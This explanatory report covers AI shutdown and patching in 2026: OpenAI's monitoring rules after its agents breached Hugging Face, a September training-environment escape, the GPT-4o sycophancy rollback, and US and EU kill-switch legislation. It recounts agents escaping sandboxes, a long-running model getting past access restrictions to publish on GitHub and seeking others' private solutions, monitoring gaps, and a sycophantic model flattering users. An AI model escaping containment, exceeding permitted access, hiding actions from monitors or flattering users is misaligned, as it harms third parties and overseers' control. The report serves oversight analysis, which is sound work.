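The rule requires staff to ask whether an alert is false, rather than whether the run has to stop. On 27 June they decided that the run did not have to stop, although the alert was genuine. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, provided that the system gave the alert its highest priority. Uncertainty about whether an alert is false now also counts in favour of stopping.

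If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the deadline would have been 12:33, so a pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. However, the two half-hours can add up, so if monitoring detects a problem at noon, the page may come at 12:30 and the pause at 13:00. If Hugging Face's tens of thousands of actions over three days means at least 20,000, agents working at that rate would take about 280 more actions in that hour. But the agents needed nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters, so stopping them within an hour would have prevented most of the harm.

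The rule still depends on people following it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alarm in time, but OpenAI says only that it expects the teams to pause. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would end a test if the people it paged did not respond. A run would then continue only if someone responded, much as with an expiring authorisation.

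OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after the event, and had tuned its monitors for the review to recognise the behaviour seen in this incident. A different kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. An early alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

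The monitoring adds computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. A developer that monitors a quarter of its inference would therefore need about 5% more computing for inference overall. OpenAI has not disclosed what share it monitors. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told The Register, a technology news site, that it would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluations. Weaker models can run without it. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement covers all tool use.

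### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses to lesser ones. The argument for taking people out of the most urgent decisions is speed. A group of people who have just woken up would be quick to respond within half an hour, but agents that share discoveries and work in parallel can do a lot in that time.

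The main objection is that even a good monitor raises many false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, and one crosses a critical boundary. If the monitor catches 95% of such cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless tasks, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real incident.

The disruption from ten false alarms a day depends on how much work each one stops. If each alarm pauses a single evaluation task for 30 minutes, the developer loses five task-hours a day, which it would hardly notice. If each alarm instead pauses an entire training run on 10,000 chips, and the pauses do not overlap, the developer loses 50,000 chip-hours a day. Its staff would soon want to raise the threshold or ignore the alarms. An automatic system should therefore pause the suspicious task immediately, save its state, and let people decide whether to stop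 the whole run.

Cyber tests make false alarms more likely because attacking software is the assigned task. OpenAI reports that the filters on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is reassuring about the products, but a filter that flags the test itself cannot distinguish an agent doing its assigned work from one searching for another target. A better trigger is a boundary that no agent has reason to cross, such as contact with a computer outside the test. The overseer can enforce this limit automatically, without interpreting the agent's intentions.

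OpenAI reports that its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company examined. But a system that flagged every action would catch all the dangerous ones, and OpenAI's August publications give no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot judge how close the company is to safe automation.

An automatic stop also fails if the monitor never receives evidence of what the agent did. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

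### From the August pause to the September pause

OpenAI slowed its research while it built the new safeguards. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. However, OpenAI had earlier suspended internal access to a long-running agent model, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

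The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the intrusion had made the new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra might be capable of cyberattacks at the most dangerous level in its safety policy.

Even so, on 20 September a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access from a restricted training environment. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch also failed. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models used tools. This pause was broader than the one in August, which had covered only one kind of training.

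OpenAI ended the wider pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on the day of the escape. In the summer, 22 days had passed between the alert of 27 June and the first stops. OpenAI had become much quicker to decide on a stop, but a quick decision was not enough if its kill switch failed.

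OpenAI did more before this restart than it had before the one in July. It barred internet access and had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes (isolated test computers), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It published the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

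According to The Tribune, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route may still exist, and the agents in July had spent days on difficult routes. The exercise still supports a restart better than the repair of one known weakness does.

### Anthropic's halted evaluations

Axios reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and traces the misconfigured tests back to April. Some of the activity had therefore gone unreported for about three months or more, whereas OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion ten days after it began.

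Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering all tool use by its most capable models. A narrow halt disrupts less work and is suitable when the fault lies in how a company set up certain tests. It offers less protection if the models would behave the same way during other work, as OpenAI's research model had done in training.

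Halting cyber evaluations also makes it harder for developers to learn what a new model can do and which safeguards it needs. A company that suspends these tests but keeps training the model knows less and less about it. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first.

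## Patching a model in use: OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback and its long-running agent model

In July and September 2026, OpenAI had to stop models altogether. When a fault is milder, a developer usually wants to correct it while people keep using the model, and can do so at four layers.

| Layer | What the developer changes | How quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The text that the harness places before every conversation, called the system prompt | Within hours | The model may not follow it |
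| Filters | Separate checks that block some requests before the model receives them, or some answers before the user does | Hours for a simple rule, longer if the filter is itself a trained model | They miss faults that nobody described to them |
| Harness | The tools, permissions, monitors and approval steps around the model | As long as any software release takes | The repair does nothing where the model runs in another harness |
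| Weights | The model itself, through further training or a return to an older set | About a day to restore an old version, often weeks or months to train a better one | Nobody can read off the side effects |

In November 2025, OpenAI began noticing that its models were mentioning goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before anyone found the cause.

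OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, that forbids mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports. The instruction is meant to suppress the habit in GPT-5.5 but does not remove it from the model's weights. PC Gamer mentions a user who still encountered the creatures after the update.

Instructions and a harness can nevertheless change behaviour greatly. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often its models break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, running the models with Codex's usual harness and system prompt, instead of the sparse instructions used in research tests, could cut the rate by more than 99%. That is a best case, and the protection disappears when someone runs the same weights without that harness and prompt.

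### Why nobody can review new weights line by line

If a programmer adds a check on order quantities to the purchasing agent's harness, a colleague can read the changed lines, called a diff, and see that the rest of the code is the same. Further training makes small changes to a vast number of weights, none of which is labeled with a behavior such as flattery. A reviewer who compares the old and new weights sees a huge table of numerical differences but can't tell what they do.

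The effects also spread beyond the behaviour the developer meant to change. OpenAI gave the goblin reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Developers therefore have to test what the new model does. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that such tests detect only what their designers thought to measure.

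Some researchers are trying to build an equivalent of the programmer's diff for AI models. GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing* quotes the original hope that people might judge a new model's safety by examining how it differs from the one already in use. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents one attempt. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared two approaches. One has a language model describe how two models' behaviour differs. The other looks for interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts. The simpler language-model approach did about as well and usually found more abstract differences. According to the abstract, the field had no established criteria for judging such comparisons.

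Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, proposes a way to find rare behaviour that an update has introduced. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score. The method takes the scores from before and after the update and exaggerates the difference:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

The tester chooses a positive number, α, and lets the model write with the amplified scores. Suppose an update raised the chance that a model begins a dangerous reply from one in a million to one in 10,000. A tester would need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to see this once. With α set to 1, the method applies the hundredfold increase a second time, which raises the chance to about one in 100.

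This method needs the scores from both versions, which a company that rents its model may not be able to get. The exaggerated model may also do things that the real one never would, so a person still has to judge each finding. The method doesn't make it easier to find faults that were equally common before the update.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that had been in its chatbot, ChatGPT, since May 2024. It finished the release the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the problem.

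OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of feedback and memory and to add fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

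OpenAI had tested the combined model as well. The automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm done by malicious users. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

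Unlike CrowdStrike, OpenAI held a small trial before the full release. The trial measured whether users liked the answers, so it did not reveal that the model was telling them what they wanted to hear.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Some users therefore had the flattering model for up to five days, with the revised system prompt in place only towards the end.

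The change to the system prompt misled people about the cause of the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the prompts from before and after the fix. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Outsiders could compare these two short texts, so they looked for the cause there. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI also blamed the original system message at first, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. The update had brought new weights as well as a new prompt, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research.

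OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when it cannot measure them exactly, and to add sycophancy to its tests. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. When a company's agent depends on a hosted model and starts behaving differently after an unannounced update, staff may spend days searching their own harness for the fault.

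### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a long-standing conjecture about a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. A few employees who were using it under monitoring saw it do things that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI described the faults and the repair on 20 July.

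In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, the workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

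In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Suppose the wholesaler requires a person to approve any order above $1,000. A check on individual orders would pass twenty $900 orders to one supplier in one night, and only a check on the whole night's work would catch them.

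OpenAI paused access to the model and changed both its weights and its harness. It trained the model to reduce its tendency to take unwanted actions without permission. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and when it trained this model to remember them, the model kept to its limits for longer. In the harness, it added a monitor that reviews the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

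OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into tests to guide the repairs. It reports that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. This is the right comparison to make, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

A user who makes the decision may be tempted to dismiss the alarm, because they started the session, want the result and may have waited days for it. Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, safety and security staff make the decision for its most serious alerts.

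### The replay and the return to use

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity and lists three examples. The model started a second coding session with a permissive setting it did not need. It explored other machines for no good reason and tried, without success, to log in to some that belonged to other employees. When its own commands hung, it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

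The last two are less reassuring than the label suggests, since both came to little because something else failed.

OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks without any serious circumvention of its safeguards. The first version of the monitor had been deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was adjusting it to interrupt people less. The company does not say how many situations it replayed, what share of the unwanted actions the monitor caught or how often it stopped harmless work, so an outsider cannot tell how much safer the model had become. The account appeared on the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, but it does not mention the intrusion or connect this model with the research model behind it.

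### Why a clean replay proves little

Replaying an incident is much less conclusive for a model than for ordinary software. If a program crashed on a certain file and the repaired version opens it, the programmer can be fairly sure the repair worked. But a model may act differently each time it is put in the same situation. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote and adds that it could not reconstruct the original situations perfectly.

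An unrepaired model will therefore pass some of the replays by chance, so the developer has to replay the old version too in order to measure what the repair changed. Suppose the developer replays 40 incidents, and the old model repeats 24 of them while the repaired model repeats six. The repair has reduced the problem by 75%. Without replaying the old model, the developer might assume it would have repeated all 40 and put the reduction at 85%.

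A small test can also miss a fault that remains after a patch. If the fault still occurs in 5% of sessions, a developer who replays 20 of them has about a 36% chance of seeing no failure. The developer would need about 300 sessions in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day could still have ten failures a day.

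Replays also cover only faults that someone has already noticed. If the developer trains the model on the same incidents, passing them may show only that the model has learned those cases. Reserving some incidents solely for the final test helps with this, but it does nothing about new kinds of fault.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet. OpenAI had based its safety case for the run on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that monitoring flagged the incident after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two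 and a half hours. It also reports that OpenAI investigated further and found similar cases whose seriousness the monitor had underrated. Some alerts had been misread because the agent failed to find the information it wanted, which seemed to indicate that it had not reached the internet.

Replaying old incidents would not have revealed the slow response, because a replay tests whether a monitor raises the alarm, not what people do next. Limited use under monitoring, as with the long-running model, gives better evidence that a repair works, but that evidence accumulates slowly.

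### When to go back and when to repair

Rollback was the right choice for GPT-4o because the update had introduced the fault, and OpenAI knew how the previous version behaved, having served it to the same users a few days earlier. Users lost the newer data and the improvements to memory and feedback, which they had received less than a week before.

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more improvements a rollback discards. To remove the goblin figure of speech with a rollback, OpenAI would have had to return to a model older than GPT-5.1 and lose several generations of improvements. An old version also brings back its own faults, including weaknesses that attackers have since learned to exploit. A company that has adapted its instructions and harness to the new model will have to test them again with the old one.

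Reverting to an earlier model would have defeated the purpose of the long-running one. Earlier models were safer in one respect, because they stopped when they met a restriction, but whatever made them stop also kept them from doing the long tasks. OpenAI could pause the long-running model because only a few employees used it. If thousands of businesses had depended on it, a pause would have interrupted their work, and OpenAI would have been under much more pressure to restore access before it finished testing.

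Sometimes a developer decides that neither course is worth the risk, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The model from the September incident will not return to training either, according to Mediafax, and OpenAI plans to start a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. Starting over wastes the computation already done. But training can reinforce unwanted behavior in ways nobody can locate in the weights, and a developer that starts over doesn't have to prove it has removed every trace of that behavior.

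### Who receives the patch

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o for everyone because the model runs on servers that OpenAI controls. Once the company changes the prompt or the weights on those servers, every later request goes to the corrected version. A faulty update spreads the same way, as the original GPT-4o update did. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

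Codex's model is hosted, but its standing instructions are in a file on the user's computer, and OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the ban on goblins. Removing that ban is harmless, but a company that forbids its coding agent to access the payroll database should not rely on an instruction in the same file, because any employee can delete it. The company should withhold the database credential from the agent or block the request at a gateway that employees cannot edit.

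## The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown laws

In 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its models, and no federal law required it to have a working way to do so. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

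### Which companies the bill covers

The draft that Lieu published, dated 13 July, defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The draft covers a company that operates a covered technology or a system containing one, offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

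The wholesaler that rents a model for its purchasing agent would have no duties under the bill. A large software company that builds a rented model into its own product might have some, but the bill does not specify how to count revenue from a product in which the model is only one part.

The computing threshold rises as computing prices fall. If an hour on one AI chip costs $3 and the chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, or 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price then halves, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations drops below the threshold, though it is just as capable. The Secretary could correct for this in the updates to both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

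### Four capabilities and a list of milder measures

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cyber-security agency. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue rules that require each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference of the model
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down

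The third is the most precise, since it could stop one customer's agents and leave everyone else's running. The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. None of the four mentions training, although OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed during a training run in September.

The bill also lists graduated measures for use when there is a credible risk of a serious incident. A company might throttle the model's speed, its users' access or its computing power, restrict one capability, suspend the model or shut it down. It might also move whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), companies would have to maintain the ability to throttle their systems. But the bill itself only requires the Secretary to consider the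 graduated measures when writing the rules, so CISA could still require nothing beyond the basic four.

The bill also does not require a company to test its kill switch before an emergency. It excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so a developer whose switch failed in use could avoid a penalty by repairing it in that time. CISA could address this by requiring regular drills in its rules.

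### From an incident to an order

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred. In the first, something sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction. In the second, the system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. In the third, the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal nobody intended. The bill's examples include removing a safety restriction without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

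The definition is broad because only the second kind requires harm. OpenAI's long-running model arguably met it when it got past restrictions on outside access so that it could post its contest results. The purchasing agent that orders twelve times as many saucepans as it should probably doesn't meet it, because it is pursuing the right goal badly.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That requirement matters a great deal because the definition of an incident covers both a mass-casualty accident and a model that hid one action from a monitor.

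The company must carry out the order. As soon as practicable, it must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation), so that nobody destroys the evidence by deleting the model; tell operators and users about the order and how it may affect them; and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or other forensic work. This requirement is sound because a company can believe it has stopped a model when a copy is still running, as OpenAI did in July.

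The bill does not specify how a company can tell a genuine order from a forged one, although a convincing forgery could interrupt thousands of businesses.

A company that disagrees with an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order has no end date, and the bill sets no conditions under which the Secretary must lift it.

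Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that barely meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the higher penalty would quickly ruin it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day and could afford to disobey for a while.

### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion?

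Lieu and Moran cite the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for their bill, which they claim addresses the problems the intrusion caused. But Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, the day the intrusion ended, and OpenAI did not announce its part until 21 July. Lieu's staff therefore wrote the definitions before the public knew what had happened.

A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

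The unreleased model is the smaller difficulty. The draft puts the condition about third parties in its definition of a covered company, not of a covered technology. OpenAI would probably be a covered company because it sells access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its research model would then be covered too if the computing behind it cost more than $100 million. OpenAI could reply that the definition refers to the same technology throughout, so a company has duties only for the models it sells. Even on that reading, OpenAI would probably have duties for Sol, and agents running on Sol took part in the intrusion.

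The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a government lawyer could argue that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition, and that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to their test. The definition of loss of control also helps OpenAI, because it repeats the exclusion and applies it to the pursuit of the goal, wherever the damage occurs. It also requires a goal that the developer did not intend, and OpenAI did intend its agents to solve the test. Relying on the harm caused looks no easier, since the government would have to show ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

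A court could decide either way. Some exclusion for testing is sensible, because developers run tests to provoke failures and would run fewer tests if they had to report every failure. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts on a computer outside the test.

Even a clear definition would have done little to stop the agents in July. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the report would have been due on 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last copy it found of the model's family. If they ran from 27 June, the date of the first alert about the test, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability might have helped more, because OpenAI was slow to block new runs and to find that last copy.

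### Kennedy's bill: the company decides

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

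According to Anews, Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and he warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay. Kennedy conceded that his bill was imperfect but called it necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

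Paul's worry about scope applies less to H.R. 9917, because its thresholds would exempt almost every maker of medical software. But a clinic's prescription checker may depend on a large developer's model, and shutting down that model would also stop the checker, even if the checker's maker had no duty to build a shutdown switch.

Leaving the decision with the company has advantages, because its engineers know the system and can act without waiting for a government department to consult two others. But the company loses money whenever it stops a model, so it may wait too long. A law like Kennedy's would not have changed the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff in June, because the company already had the authority to stop the run and misjudged the danger.

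### The FRONTIER Act: suspension before harm occurs

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by California Republican Jay Obernolte with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is mainly about audits, safety reports and incident reporting. Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This goes further than H.R. 9917 because the Secretary would not have to wait for an incident and could order training to stop.

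The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

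The Secretary can issue a provisional order after making a preliminary determination, and later a final order. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem before issuing the provisional order, but can issue it first if the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, for example, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If the developer waits until that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, which in this example leaves five days after the deadline for the hearing decision. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. The Secretary must lift it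 earlier if the risk has passed.

If officials lose interest, an order under H.R. 9917 stays in force, while one under the FRONTIER Act expires. A legal order can lapse more safely than a technical stop order because the developer still has to choose to restart the model. But a reckless developer would make that choice, and the Secretary would have to keep track of expiration dates.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. But section 8 does not require developers to build a kill switch beforehand, nor does it provide for an inspection after an order.

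Section 8 could have applied to OpenAI's research model, because it covers internal use and has no exclusion for tests. The Secretary would still have had to find a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which would have been difficult before anyone knew what the agents could do.

The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as drafted. The FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could therefore challenge a Homeland Security order based on such a risk. The FRONTIER Act exempts any law that expressly refers to section 8, so adding one sentence to H.R. 9917 would probably remove the conflict.

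### California's order and the European rules

On 18 September California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight, blaming the federal government's failure to act, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order told two state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require a kill switch for frontier models, with independent checks that it keeps working, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order itself does not require anyone to install one. The agencies also had to consider placing auditors inside AI laboratories and widening the range of incidents that companies must report.

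In 2024 Newsom vetoed a similar proposal, SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The independent check is new, and H.R. 9917 doesn't provide one until after an order.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could prevent California from requiring that check. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Requiring a kill switch falls outside these areas, but requiring developers to let an outsider test it looks like third-party auditing. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws offering people more protection than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states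 can exceed.

The European Union has already passed a law with stop rules, the EU AI Act of 2024, but those rules do not yet apply. They cover "high-risk" systems, which the act defines mainly by use, such as choosing job applicants or running critical infrastructure. A small program that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, while the wholesaler's purchasing agent probably would not, even if it used a much larger model.

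Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Among other things, an overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The American bills do not mention a safe state. The wholesaler's stock-migration agent could meet the Article 14 standard by finishing its current batch before it halts.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its released system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, the businesses using it. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall also takes it out of use where it is already installed. Like Kennedy's bill, Article 20 relies on the company to act first, but it legally requires the company to do so. A breach of the rules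 is enough to trigger this duty, even without a catastrophe.

Both articles were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

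| Measure | Who decides on a stop | What triggers it | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security; the company may also act by itself | A covered incident that has occurred | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, revision under discussion |
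| California's order | Nobody yet | None yet | Recommendations were due on 16 November |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 20 | The person overseeing the system; the provider | A need to intervene; a suspected breach of the rules | In force, but these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

### Services that depend on a model

An order to stop a popular model would disrupt every business that uses it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern within days of H.R. 9917's introduction. If the developer of the wholesaler's model received such an order, the purchasing agent might fail before the notice to users arrived. The wholesaler's staff could order saucepans themselves for a week, but a hospital that used the same model to check prescriptions would need an alternative within minutes.

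The sponsors reply that the government's tools would match the severity of the incident, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if somebody can stop it.

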